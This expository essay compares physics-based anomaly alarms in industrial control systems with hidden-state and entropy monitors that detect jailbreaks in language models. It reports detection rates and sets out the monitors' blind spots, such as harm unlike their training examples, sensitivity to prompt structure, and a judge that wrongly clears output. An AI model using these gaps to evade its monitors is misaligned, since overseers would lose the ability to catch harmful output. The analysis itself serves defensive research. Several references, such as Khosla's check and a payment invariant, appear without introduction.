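In a water-treatment plant, engineers can monitor a real conservation law. Water doesn't appear or vanish, so the level in a tank obeys

new level = old level + α(inflow − outflow),

where α converts a flow into a change of level.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) describes alarms based on this equation for SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use for security experiments. For each tank, a program predicts the water level from the flow meters and compares it with the level sensor's reading. It averages the difference over several readings and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set by experiment.

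Suppose the water in a tank rises by 1 millimetre per second, the program takes a reading every five seconds, and the threshold is 20 millimetres. If the level sensor sticks and the program keeps predicting from the last good reading, the gaps are 5, 10, 15 millimetres and so on. Their average first exceeds 20 millimetres at the eighth reading, 40 seconds after the sensor stuck.

If the tank is watertight and has no other pipes, this alarm means that at least one reading is wrong. The operator can't tell from the alarm whether a sensor has failed, the tank is leaking or someone has tampered with the data.

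Nijsse and colleagues measured how many attacks such alarms detect. They extracted relations from records of normal operation, using readings five seconds apart. Some were mass balances, and others linked pumps and valves to flows, since a stopped pump should pass no water. In tests on recordings of 35 attacks on SWaT, five relations detected 12 attacks and nine detected 20. The relations held in all 25 batches of normal data from SWaT and two other water systems, one of them simulated. With only 25 batches, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 11 per cent.

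An earlier audit cited in the paper found similar results, with 13 to 16 of 36 attacks detected. Conservation of mass holds everywhere in the plant, but the program can check it only where there are meters. The program also misses violations small enough to fall within its tolerance band.

Some of the invariants these systems use don't follow from a law of nature. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract possible relations, then keeps those that hold strongly enough in the plant's data. For SWaT, it kept the five relations that passed a statistical cut-off. Some of its relations express conservation of flow, but others link pressure to flow in a way that depends on the pipes, so they could stop holding after a repair even if nothing is wrong.

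*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) compares each sensor reading with an estimate from a model of the vehicle's motion. The estimate comes from equations of motion rather than a balance of mass or energy, but the alarm works in much the same way. It uses a *cumulative sum* test, which adds up errors over time and so can detect a persistent error even when no single reading looks unusual. Suppose every position reading is wrong by 0.5 metres in the same direction. The program subtracts an allowance of 0.2 metres for ordinary noise and adds the remaining 0.3 to a running total. If the alarm is set to go off when the total exceeds 3 metres, it goes off at the eleventh reading.

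Nijsse and colleagues also use their relations to address the problem with training data. Before the coordinator accepts an update, the plant that sent it must prove cryptographically that its training data obey the relations, without revealing the data. In two of the three water systems, the check rejected all the invented data that broke relations between sensors. But a plant could prove this about honest data and then train on different data, and the proof wouldn't reveal the switch. The approach also depends on data that obey physical laws, so it couldn't detect invented documents, which have no mass balance to check.

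### Hidden states and entropy in language models

Nobody has found a quantity that stays constant while a language model behaves well and changes when it doesn't. Several monitors published in 2026 instead learn from examples how a model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, tend to differ between harmful and harmless text. They are meant to catch problems such as *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

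In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) track *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Normally only the last layer produces a prediction, but they apply the model's final output step to a middle layer's hidden states and calculate the entropy of the resulting prediction. Their best score for a prompt is the proportion of steps from one token to the next at which this entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

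The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and the ordinary harmless ones from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In a further test, the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench and were written to resemble harmful ones.

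| Model | AUROC, ordinary harmless prompts | AUROC, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.76 | 0.44 |

In the last column, the harmless prompts usually got the higher scores. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score responds to a prompt's structure, not its meaning. They describe it as a comparison with a chosen set of harmless prompts, not an absolute detector. They leave comparing it with simple alternatives, such as the prompt's length or topic, to later work, so we can't yet tell how much the entropy adds.

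*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors hidden states while the model writes its answer. It uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions to estimate a harmless region and a malicious region in the space of hidden states. If the hidden states stay too close to the malicious region for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and has a language model judge the text.

They tested this on four models with 12 types of jailbreak, based on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. On average about 5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with about 65 per cent without the defence. They report this result as a defence rate of 95 per cent, but by the same measure an unprotected model has a defence rate of 35 per cent.

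The judge prevents many false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, the full system blocked none of 200 general requests and 1.5 per cent of 250 harmless but sensitive ones, not counting those the model refused anyway. Without the judge, the rate over both sets combined was 18.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues expect the two regions will need recalibrating for specialised fields such as medicine, and for new kinds of attack.

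*AERIC* (2026) tests a hidden-state monitor, trained mainly on openly harmful text, on conversations and advice in which the harm is only implied. Its AUROC was about 0.71 on the conversations, which came from the DiaSafety dataset, and between 0.83 and 0.86 on the advice. The monitor slowed the model by only about 2 per cent because it uses hidden states that the model already computes.

The researchers set the score's alarm threshold so that no more than 10 per cent of safe examples would trigger it in held-out data like the training data. They then gave two models harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench. The alarm went off within the first 64 tokens of the answer for 47 to 74 per cent of the requests. In most of these cases it went off within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may be reacting largely to the request. The two collections contain no harmless requests, so the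 test doesn't show whether the 10 per cent limit on false alarms holds on new data.

All three monitors rely on statistical regularities. Nothing in a transformer's equations keeps its entropy falling or its hidden states inside a region. Nikolenko and colleagues found that entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma. They had to measure the direction separately for each model, and they warn that further training could change it. The water alarm goes off when readings contradict a law of physics, whereas these monitors go off when text resembles harmful examples in some respect, and that text may still be harmless. A monitor stays silent when the text doesn't resemble the examples closely enough, which may also happen with a kind of harm that the examples don't include.

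### False alarms and misses

When normal and faulty readings overlap, a lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. With a threshold about 15 per cent lower, Khosla's check would catch 320 of the 400 exponent flips instead of 304, but it would also flag the largest difference that Khosla saw on a healthy chip. No usable threshold helps with flips in the lowest fraction digits, because they change the sums by less than ordinary rounding does.

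How many false alarms we can accept depends on the consequences of each one. A language model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer does 224 matrix multiplications to compute each token. At one false alarm per million multiplications, there would be one about every 4,500 tokens. This hardly matters if the only response is to repeat a single multiplication.

A false alarm about harmful text is more disruptive, because it may interrupt a user or require a person to read the conversation. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 64 per cent of harmful answers and flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. In 100,000 answers, it catches 64 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,990 harmless ones, or about 156 false alarms for every harmful answer caught. TrajGuard addresses this problem with a judge that takes a second look before the system blocks anything, but a harmful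 answer still gets through if the judge wrongly clears it.

Better measurements can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time. Gao and colleagues point out that many chips add up a matrix product in single precision and round it to 16 bits only at the end. Checking the sums before that rounding allows an alarm threshold about 1,000 times smaller.

An exact invariant avoids the trade-off because its readings don't vary in normal operation. If the payment program counts in whole pence, s + r is always exactly 10,000, so the monitor can raise an alarm when the total is off by even a penny. It then catches every error that changes the total, and it gives no false alarms as long as the records are read correctly.
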